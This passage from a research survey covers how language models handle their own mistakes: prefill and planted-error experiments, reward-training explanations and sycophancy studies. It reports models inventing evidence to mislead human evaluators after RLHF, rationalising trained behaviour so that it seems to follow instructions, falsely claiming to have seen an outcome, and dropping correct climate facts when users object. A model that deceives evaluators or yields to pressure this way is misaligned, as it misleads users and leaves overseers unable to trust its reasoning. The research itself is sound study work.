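$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the mistake is in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy when the mistake is in the user's message}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 20% of the mistakes in its own turn has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a blind spot of 97% on school word problems. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

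Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the mistakes in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on, so the model was plainly able to find these mistakes. Because the test contains only mistakes, it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

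The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model has to reply when the mistake is in the user's message but can stop when the mistake is in its own turn, as it did in Tsui's example of 1 + 1. A model that stops after a wrong answer has failed to correct it but hasn't defended it. "Wait" may work partly because it prevents the model from stopping. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the mistake from the effect of where it appears. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment doesn't have this problem, because the model had to answer again every time.

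Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train assistants. In four widely used collections, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that signal a correction, because people write up finished answers and leave out their false starts. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. The reasoning models that Tsui tested had little or no blind spot. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. So a model that writes one token at a time can still revise its first answer.

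### Are planted mistakes a fair test?

Tsui planted the mistakes that the models failed to correct, which could distort the results in two ways. Planted mistakes may be cruder than a model's own, and so easier to spot in a user's message, which would exaggerate the blind spot. Or a model may detect that the words aren't its own and abandon them more readily, which would understate it.

Tsui partly addresses the worry about crude mistakes by testing models on mistakes they had actually made and left uncorrected. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message instead, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. That is a minimum for how often they could have corrected themselves, since a model that misses a mistake in both places may lack the knowledge to recognize it. The rate is far below GPT-4's 87% in the snowballing study, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues pointed the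 model to the exact claim to check, whereas Tsui's models had to find the mistake themselves.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models notice prefills, working with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. They wrote 1,527 harmless either/or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then planted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in an earlier turn. They recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference and whether, when asked, it said that someone else had written the text.

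Only four of the eight models tested could detect prefills better than chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of planted texts that opposed its preference, depending on where they were placed, and never flagged text it had written itself. With the most helpful prompting, it flagged 95% of planted reasoning. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a strong model will mistake planted words for its own.

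But across models, noticing the planted text was almost unrelated to abandoning it (a correlation of 0.08). When the planted text was the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign but still went along with it in 28% of cases. When the text was in an earlier turn, in 28% of cases the model returned to its own preference without flagging the text. Whether the text went against the model's preference mattered much more. If it did, the odds that the model would abandon it were between 6.5 and 32.4 times higher.

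This weakens the objection but also limits the view. Opus 4.5 abandoned 48.6% of the planted reasoning that opposed its preference, so a stable preference can often overcome text in the model's own turn. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the model had such a preference. On a question like whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 was only guessing, so it had no stable preference to overcome its first answer.

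The objection doesn't apply to the experiments in which models wrote their own first answers. These include the snowballing study and the main comparison in Kumaran and colleagues' study, where the researchers only hid or showed the model's actual choice.

### What happens over a longer text

In a long chain of thought, a model can keep building on a bad guess, as gpt-oss-20b did before settling on the year 2005. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* also measured where such wrong answers first appear in the reasoning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they first appeared 45.7% of the way through when the model reasoned briefly and 17.2% of the way through when it reasoned at length.

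The researchers read this as wrong answers appearing earlier, but counted in words they probably appeared later, because the longer reasoning had more than eight times as much text. The change is in how much text follows the wrong answer. At high effort, more than four-fifths of the reasoning came after the wrong answer first appeared, and that answer kept coming back, often with invented details. In mathematics, too, the first candidate answer in a chain of thought tends to be the final one.

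Reasoning for longer rarely led gpt-oss-20b to abandon a correct answer. On SimpleQA, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned briefly. Grok-3 mini, by contrast, made fewer errors when it reasoned for longer, mostly because it declined more often.

Chakrabarti studied how one false claim leads to another in long factual answers. Some of the link arises because models get many things wrong on hard topics, but it remained in answers that mixed true and false claims. In the largest model he compared, with 8 billion parameters, 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported. He reports that the rate was 1.71 times as high after an unsupported claim, which implies about 50%. In the smallest model, the figures were 74% and about 80%. The ratio can therefore make larger models sound worse than they are, since it was higher for the largest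 model even though a smaller share of that model's claims were unsupported in both cases.

The model's uncertainty rises as it begins a false claim, but falls by half within one token. It then continues confidently from the mistake. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to intervene between a false claim and the next claim. He made the weaker model less likely to choose words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, and this prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. Some of that improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge, although he kept the average disagreement between the two fixed to guard against this.

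### Agents that ignore their own experiments

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a video in which the YouTuber FatherPhi asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a pen horizontally with both hands and let go of one end. ChatGPT predicted that the free end would pivot downward. He let go on camera and the pen stayed level, but ChatGPT told him, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected." It could identify the pen's color and brand, so it had some visual information from the video. Its reply is a clear case of confabulation, but nobody showed ChatGPT the video without first asking for a prediction, so we can't tell whether the prediction caused the false report.

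The same article covers a much larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran agents, which are models that can use tools, more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a hidden circuit. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the runs with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and change of belief.

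In 68% of the labeled runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and it revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26%. One of the researchers, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, told Science News that the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even with clear evidence against it.

These figures cover more than failures to abandon a first answer. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on tasks that mainly require following a procedure, where there may be no hypothesis to give up. The figure was still 60% on tasks that depend on testing hypotheses. But the study didn't hide the agents' earlier text from them, as Kumaran and colleagues did with models' answers, so it can't show that the earlier text caused this. When Ríos-García and colleagues inserted steps from failed runs into an agent's history, its success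 rate on procedural tasks hardly changed, which suggests that earlier text was not the cause.

Agents may also fail to revise because they can't work out what the evidence implies. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) found that agents reliably revised their hypotheses when they saw a piece of evidence on its own. They could also find the decisive observation in a full experimental record once they knew what each possible cause predicted, but they couldn't derive those predictions themselves. An agent like that will keep its first hypothesis even if its earlier writing has no influence on it.

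*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a result that is even harder to reconcile with this view. The researchers edited datasets to remove the evidence for the correct answer or make it point to a different one, then ran the agents again. Agents running on Claude noticed when the evidence was gone, but often gave the original answer anyway. Each run was separate, so the agents had no earlier answer of their own to defend.

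## The view that training rewards justifying an answer

A third explanation starts with how developers train models. If training gives high scores to well-argued answers and nothing for admitting doubt, a model may learn to argue for whatever answer it has. The argument has four steps:

1. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so an invented reason costs nothing if the answer is right.
2. On average, a guess scores higher than an admission of doubt.
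3. When people score the whole response, a convincing explanation raises the score.
4. A model earns nothing for giving up a conclusion that it can't support.

### What a guess is worth

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student guessing on an exam. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a mistake and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's first answer has a 30% chance of being right, it earns 0.3 points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

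As an alternative, they suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.5, a mistake costs 1 point, so the 30% guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

Now suppose that the same model keeps working and finds a different answer with a 60% chance of being right. These are its average scores:

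| Response | Right-or-wrong grading | Mistakes cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer (30%) | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Switch to the new answer (60%) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

So the fourth step of the argument is too strong. Right-or-wrong grading does reward a model for abandoning its first answer if it has a better one, but never for switching to "I don't know". The quality of the reasons doesn't affect any score in the table. Reinforcement learning strengthens the whole text of a high-scoring response, so when a 30% guess turns out to be right, training also strengthens any invented reason that came with it.

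Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A language model grades four of the ten and may mark a confident bluff as correct. But they didn't test the effect of scoring by training models under different rules. Their argument is also only about guessing, which is the first part of the behavior. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts and didn't defend any of them.

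### Explanations that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the third step directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of responses, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on a task where it had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They then gave 35 evaluators three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

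The evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards, although the model was hardly any more accurate. With a second reward, based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

The model already invented evidence for its wrong answers before RLHF, but the training made its arguments more convincing. Before RLHF, some of the evidence was irrelevant or made no sense, and one argument began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot.

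Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for choosing the correct answer. The resulting model misled evaluators much less, partly because its explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. Since both rewards were applied to the same starting model, this is good evidence that the type of reward matters. But the task required an argument for one of the two answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model free to express doubt would have learned to hide it.

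In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how explanations affect readers. They showed high school graduates eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions, with 25 people per version, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

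| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and post hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and post hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. Both made people accept more answers overall, and neither helped them reject wrong ones. But full reasoning raised acceptance only for right answers, so people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with it and 53.8% without it. Post hoc explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 such judgments per version.

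The participants' ratings fit the reward argument better. In 83.0% of cases, people said the post hoc explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those explanations after R1 had answered. Using such ratings as a reward would train a model to write explanations unconnected to how it reached its answers.

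### When only the answer counts

Outcome rewards don't depend on anyone finding the reasoning convincing. What they do to the reasoning is less clear.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, before and after outcome-only training on 40 kinds of puzzle. After training, the model's answer depended less on its reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, as measured by a version of the cutting test. In 17 tasks, another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone less often than before.

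On tasks where both measures ended up low, a copy of the model trained to answer without reasoning did as well or slightly better. The model could learn these tasks without reasoning, so the reward did little to encourage useful reasoning. On a task of rearranging a grid of numbers, for instance, its reasoning could shrink to a vague plan even as its accuracy improved. But both measures reliably rose on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Outcome rewards therefore seem to leave the reasoning unconstrained when a model doesn't need it, which is different from rewarding the model for defending its answer.

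Other studies had mixed results on how training changes the faithfulness of reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that outcome-only training made small models hallucinate more in the reasoning behind correct answers. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often made reasoning less faithful in models that take images as well as text. In *FaithRL* (2026), standard reinforcement learning did not meaningfully change the share of faithful steps, which was 51.4% before training.

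### What RFEval measures

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, compared versions of the same model that had been trained differently. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. This counterfactual intervention shows what the model would have done if its reasoning had begun differently.

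They define reasoning faithfulness by two conditions. The first is stance consistency, which means that the reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or that the model identifies the specific flaw that made it change its mind. The second is causal influence, which means that the inserted argument changes the conclusion of the model's later reasoning or its final answer. In symbols:

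$$\text{RF} = \chi(o) \times \chi(o') \times \kappa(o, o')$$

Here *o* is the normal output and *o′* is the output after the insertion. χ is 1 if an output is consistent and 0 if not, and κ is 1 if the insertion changed something and 0 if not. A model has to meet every condition to count as faithful. The score covers only cases where the inserted argument contradicted the model's original reasoning. Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of these cases failed.

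They then compared training stages within two families of models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written examples. The table shows the percentage of cases that counted as faithful:

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised only | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | not tested |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

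Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the faithfulness score by about 14 points in MiMo and 10 in Olmo. The researchers conclude that supervised training largely preserves faithfulness, but Olmo lost 4.5 points from supervised training alone. The size of that loss is also uncertain, because only 42% of cases qualified for scoring with the base Olmo model, compared with 70% after supervised training. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo's score, so it doesn't always reduce faithfulness.

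A model can get a low score without defending wrong answers. It counts as unfaithful if it ignores the inserted argument and gives the right answer without saying what was wrong with the argument, but it can count as faithful if it follows the argument to a wrong answer. Han, Lee and Do suggest that such "silent corrections" help explain the low scores in mathematics and code. Some of the drop after reinforcement learning could therefore come from models getting better at recovering from a bad start.

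Their check of an actual reward is easier to interpret. They took a reward for step-by-step reasoning from an open reproduction of DeepSeek R1's training and used it to score outputs from four models. Outputs whose reasoning agreed with their answer averaged 0.63 and the others averaged 0.67, although in two of the models the consistent outputs scored slightly higher. A model trained on this reward would gain almost nothing by making its reasoning agree with its answer.

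### Arguing for a trained preference

Unlike these studies, *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) gave a model a preference and then asked it to act against that preference. Howe and Carroll trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B, another small open model, to comply with harmful requests, to favor safe bets, to favor risky ones, to choose an immediate payoff, or to wait for a larger one. The reward depended on what the model did, with a penalty for bad formatting, and didn't score the quality of its reasoning.

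The researchers then added principles to the prompt, and these called for the opposite of the trained behavior. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and increasingly argued that their trained behavior satisfied the principles. One model had learned to choose immediate payoffs, but the principles called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit. It misread a principle about helpfulness and played down one about creating value, arguing that "I may not even need it in a year." Another model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the essay would make people angry, raise awareness and so help combat racism.

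Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term they borrow from Kunda. The comparison to human reasoning works fairly well, since copies of the same model argued for caution or for risk depending on which one training had rewarded. Such arguments can convince whoever checks the reasoning that a model followed its instructions when it didn't.

Howe and Carroll used only one model and ran each experiment only once. For the bets and payoffs, the prompt asked the model which answer it thought was correct before it worked through the principles, so having already written an answer may explain part of the result. When the researchers instead told the model to apply the principles directly, it followed them more often, but training still usually made its reasoning more motivated. All of the training examples rewarded the behavior that the principles later forbade, and Howe and Carroll doubt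 that a leading developer would train a model that way.

### Older models and newer ones

GPT-4 and ChatGPT were already inventing factors and flights to justify wrong answers in 2023, before training on long chains of thought became common, so outcome rewards for reasoning can't be the original cause. Human feedback could still be a cause, since OpenAI had used it on both models, but it isn't necessary. The Llama model in Wen and colleagues' study was already making up evidence when it had only been trained to imitate written answers and arguments.

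Some reasoning models also rationalize less than older chat models. DeepSeek R1 contradicted itself far less often than GPT-4o-mini in the test with reversed questions, and the reasoning models in Tsui's study were much better at correcting their own mistakes. If outcome rewards mainly taught models to defend their answers, the reasoning models should have done worse on both. The results make more sense if outcome rewards also teach models to backtrack, because backtracking often leads to the right answer.

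The 2026 review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a similar split between types of reward. In one study it covers, outcome-based training made reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement then leveled off. In another, reward models that scored the entire chain of thought preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones. The view is therefore more convincing for rewards based on approval than for rewards based on correct answers.

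A controlled comparison would train three copies of one model on the same questions for the same number of steps, changing only the reward. The first would earn points for correct answers, the second for approval from raters, and the third for correct answers with a penalty for mistakes. A fourth copy would get no further training. Each reward would need several training runs, because results can vary by chance from one run to the next.

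The test should use questions that the model first answers incorrectly, but where it rejects the claims supporting that answer when asked about them separately. Researchers would then count how often each copy invents support and how often it changes its answer. They would compare the copies only on wrong first answers, since a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to defend. They would also include some questions with correct first answers, to detect a copy that has learned to abandon every answer. If the reward is the cause, the copy trained for approval should defend its mistakes more often than the others. If having written an answer makes a model defend it, all four copies should defend their mistakes about equally often, and hiding the answer should make each of them change it more often.

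## The view that models usually do revise, and often too readily

The last view accepts that models sometimes defend wrong answers, but holds that this is uncommon, and that a model is more likely to drop a correct answer because a user objects. Some of the evidence was covered earlier. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logic puzzles by 24 points, and it couldn't have helped that much if it only defended a first guess. Reasoning models also rarely argued for contradictory answers when Arcuschin and colleagues reversed a question.

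### Recovering from a planted mistake

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether reasoning models can recover when something goes wrong partway through their reasoning. They used nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic puzzles that every model had already solved, so any new failure would probably come from the changes they made to the reasoning.

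They stopped each chain of thought 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and made one of seven changes:

- They added a step written by a different model.
- They had another model reword all the reasoning so far.
- They filled the latest step with random characters until it was unreadable.
- They replaced the latest step with a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- They added a faulty step.
- They added a false mathematical "fact".
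- They replaced the latest step with the start of a chain of thought about something else.

The model then wrote the rest of the reasoning eight times. The researchers counted the model as having recovered if at least five attempts reached the right answer.

Most models recovered nearly every time, whichever change the researchers made. In a problem about a two-digit number with a 5 placed in front of it, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying such a number by 9. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even when the researchers inserted five faulty steps, with the model's own reasoning in between.

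Recovery was weaker when the change came early, and weakest in the smallest model. To see whether the problem was the small model's reasoning up to that point or its ability to continue, von Recum and colleagues swapped models at the 30% mark. The smallest model recovered on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own reasoning and 67.1% when it continued the reasoning of QwQ-32B, one of the strongest. QwQ-32B recovered on 99.3% of problems from its own reasoning and 97.1% from the smallest model's. In these swaps, recovery depended far more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model started it.

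The models often recovered by expressing doubt. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. That share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording instead removed most of the doubt from the existing text, and the models then expressed less doubt in what they wrote next. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it preserved the meaning.

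Lanham and colleagues found that rewording made little difference to an older model that wasn't trained to reason at length. In the newer models, the style of the first few steps could affect how much reasoning followed. After a rewording, seven of the nine wrote 22% to 62% less. The other two wrote more than three times as much, so the loss of expressions of doubt can't fully explain the changes in length.

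These high recovery rates don't show that the models can abandon a wrong conclusion of their own, because every chain of thought in the study had originally led to the right answer. The text before the change was mostly sound, and by the 90% mark it may well have contained the answer. To recover, a model only had to reject one bad step and continue. A model that chose its answer in advance and ignored everything after that would also have got a perfect score. The early changes did the most damage, and they also left the model with the smallest amount of sound reasoning to return to.

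The same paper has some evidence that doesn't depend on the model's first answer being right. It reports a test in which a model reads a faulty solution and has to find the first wrong step. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, found that step in 91% of arithmetic solutions, compared with 44% for GPT-4. A reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did much better than the ordinary version at finding errors in word sorting (50.8% against 2.8%), but no better in arithmetic (76.4% against 76.0%). The models didn't make the mistakes in this test themselves, but a model that can't find mistakes at all has little chance of correcting its own.

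### Evidence that should change the answer

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models evidence against the models' own conclusions. Their benchmark tests defeasible reasoning, which means drawing reasonable conclusions that later facts can overturn. If you know only that an animal is a bird, you can conclude that it flies, until you learn that it is a penguin. The researchers used made-up words such as "Kitylu" instead of real ones so that models couldn't rely on what they remembered about penguins.

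Each conversation starts with some general rules and a hypothesis, then reveals one fact at a time. After each fact, the model answers whether the hypothesis holds (yes, no or unknown). In default reasoning tasks, the rules hold unless there is an exception, and the model also labels the new fact as strengthening the hypothesis, weakening it or having no effect. In inheritance tasks, properties pass down from a category to its members unless something blocks them.

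To measure confirmation bias, the researchers looked at turns where the model had answered yes just before the new fact arrived. They compared its accuracy when the new fact supported the hypothesis with its accuracy when the fact defeated it:

$$\text{BiasGap} = \text{Acc}(\text{supporting}) - \text{Acc}(\text{defeating})$$

A model that is right 90% of the time after supporting facts and 30% of the time after defeating ones has a gap of 0.6. A gap of zero means it is equally accurate after both.

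The researchers tested nine models, including Qwen3-32B with extended thinking both off and on. The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task type. The table gives some of the gaps. Its last column shows how often the model kept its initial answer in default reasoning conversations where the correct answer changed.

| Model | Gap, default reasoning | Gap, inheritance | Kept initial answer |
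|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.67 | 0.30 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.01 | 0.07 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 12% |

The figure "17 of 19" makes the bias sound more uniform than it is. One of the 17 is the default reasoning result for Qwen3-32B with thinking on, where the gap of 0.008 is statistically detectable with thousands of turns but far too small to matter. At the other extreme, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5% of defeating facts in default reasoning.

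The strangest result comes from GPT-5-mini, which correctly labeled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis but changed its answer correctly in only 20.3% of those same turns. This doesn't show that the model recognized the problem and then overrode it, because it answered the question about the hypothesis before labeling the fact, so the label couldn't have informed the answer.

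When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the two questions for some models, the results got worse. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labeling defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%, and the gap for Qwen3-32B with thinking off grew from 0.670 to 0.816. The high label scores therefore seem to depend partly on the model working through the other question first. GPT-5-mini often missed the turn where it should have changed its answer, but it kept its initial answer throughout in only 2% of the conversations where the correct answer changed.

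Another weakness of the gap as a measure of confirmation bias is that it uses only turns where the model last said yes. A model that leans toward yes would appear to show confirmation bias even if its earlier answer had no effect on its current one. The study doesn't test the opposite case, in which the model has said no and the new fact supports the hypothesis.

The best evidence here for the skeptical view is the effect of extended thinking on Qwen3-32B. With the same model answering the same questions, extended thinking cut the gap from 0.670 to 0.008 in default reasoning and from 0.30 to 0.07 in inheritance. But GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and its gap in default reasoning was as large as Qwen3-32B's without thinking. The study included only these two reasoning setups, so it can't show which result is more typical.

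### Giving up a correct answer

Sycophancy means changing an answer to agree with the user rather than because of evidence. UNESCO and University College London tested for it in *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, a report they released at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and then by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model gave up some correct answers, and some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

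*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this pressure, and that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first objection. That objection contained no argument or evidence, so these early concessions are hard to see as anything but sycophancy.

A fall of 31 to 35 points means that the models kept most of their correct answers, although Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that after repeated prompting every model "gave up on providing correct answers". The "eight in ten" figure is a share of the answers that changed, not of all the answers that the researchers challenged. Eight-tenths of the total drop is about 25 to 28 points, so the first objection overturned roughly a quarter of the answers. That's still a terrible result,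 given that the user offered no reason.

The results may also vary a lot between models. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, notes that the report names only two of the 15 models in this experiment and gives no results for each model. He ran his own version in 27 conversations about three false climate claims. None of the three chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, mostly after he claimed to be a climate scientist. The test is tiny, and a chatbot can stop calling a claim false without endorsing it. But the results suggest that users shouldn't assume the UNESCO figures apply to current chatbots.

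The UNESCO experiment started only from correct answers, so it can't directly show whether models give in more often than they defend a mistake. But on textbook-style climate questions, the best models were right 88% to 96% of the time, so they had few mistakes to defend. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions, gets 92 right, and faces an objection to every answer. If it gives up a third of its correct answers and defends all of its mistakes, it gives in wrongly about 31 times and defends a mistake eight times.

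So on easy questions, even a model that never admits a mistake can give up right answers more often than it defends wrong ones. Defending wrong answers becomes relatively more common on hard questions, where the model makes more mistakes. The same happens if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, which they presumably do when they know something about the subject.

### Explaining a mistake after learning the truth

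Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found that models made very few excuses when shown that they were wrong, which suggests that they are not strongly inclined to defend their judgments. The study used three handwritten answers to an exam question, "What is happiness? Are you happy?", from people aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hedged, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets. Six models tried to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and stated their confidence. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model to explain its choices.

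In their explanations, the models blamed the text or the setup in only four of the 603 sessions. This rate somewhat understates how often they made excuses for mistakes, because in some sessions they had made none. In the basic version of the task, for example, the models got all three matches right in 83 of 219 sessions. Lee also detected blame by searching for set phrases, which could miss subtler excuses. But even if the true number were several times higher, excuses would still be rare.

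A model could admit its mistakes fluently and still judge poorly. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. In some, it admitted that it had treated enthusiasm for sports and a grammatical slip as signs of a teenager. It also opened 108 of the explanations by thanking the user. Yet in the basic version, it was the most confident of the six models, at 88%, and the least accurate, at 23%, when random guessing would have scored 33%.

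DeepSeek V4 also had the most mistakes to explain, which could account for some of the self-criticism, but not much, because GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and used the word in only two of 114 explanations. A bigger limitation is that every session started afresh, so Lee couldn't test whether a model that had just described its own stereotyping would avoid it on the next try.

The study also can't show whether the models were accepting the truth or just what the user told them, because the revealed ages were real in every session. A useful follow-up would sometimes reveal false ages, including to models that had matched the answers correctly. If those models then apologized for stereotyping just as fluently, the apologies would be another form of sycophancy.

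### Yielding to a person and revising on evidence

People who think that models defend wrong judgments have a good reply to the climate results. A model that drops a correct answer because a user objects is yielding to disagreement, whether or not the user has any evidence. That doesn't show that the model can revise, which means changing an answer because of evidence, whoever presents it.

By Bayes' rule, an objection without evidence should usually lower a model's confidence only slightly. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a climate fact, and a user is twice as likely to object if the model is wrong as if it is right. The objection should lower the model's confidence only to about 90%. A measurement that is 100 times more likely if the model is wrong than if it is right should lower it to about 16%, so the model should change its answer. A model that reacts to the tone of the user's message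 could easily get both cases wrong.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested 19 models by giving them climate claims with evidence, then having a user dispute that evidence. The researchers varied the type of pressure to see whether each model's judgment still matched the evidence. The disputes exposed failures that didn't show up in neutral tests, so a model's ability to read evidence correctly doesn't guarantee that it will stick to that evidence when a user objects.

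One model can also have both faults, as Gemma 3 12B did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. The climate report supports this less directly. Global Issues also reports that even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. A model that misreads evidence that often will sometimes keep a wrong answer because it doesn't see the error.

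A count of changed answers doesn't distinguish a model that defends its answer with a health agency's data from one that just repeats itself. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) challenged fixed initial answers from 14 models and sorted the replies by whether the model stood by its own position, deferred to an outside source or yielded to the user. It also recorded whether each reply offered a bare assertion, some reasoning, a vague appeal to authority or a named source. Someone would still have to check whether the reasoning was sound and whether the source supported the claim, because an invented source would otherwise count as strong support.

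A test that covers only one fault, either abandoning correct answers or defending wrong ones, can reward the other. In the UNESCO experiment, all the challenged answers were correct, so a model that never revised an answer would have got a perfect score. Tsui's test uses planted mistakes, so it can reward a model that revises too readily. A developer who trained a model to do well on only one of these tests could make it do worse on the other.

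## Is this the same thing as unfaithful reasoning or anchoring?

The four views disagree partly because researchers have measured different things. Some altered the written reasoning, some gave the model new evidence, and some showed it an earlier answer. It is easy to read any of their results as proof that models rationalize, but they bear on separate questions:

- Faithfulness: does the text report what actually produced the answer?
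- Motivated reasoning or confirmation bias: does the reasoning lean toward a particular conclusion?
- Anchoring: did something the model saw early, such as a number or a hint, move its answer?

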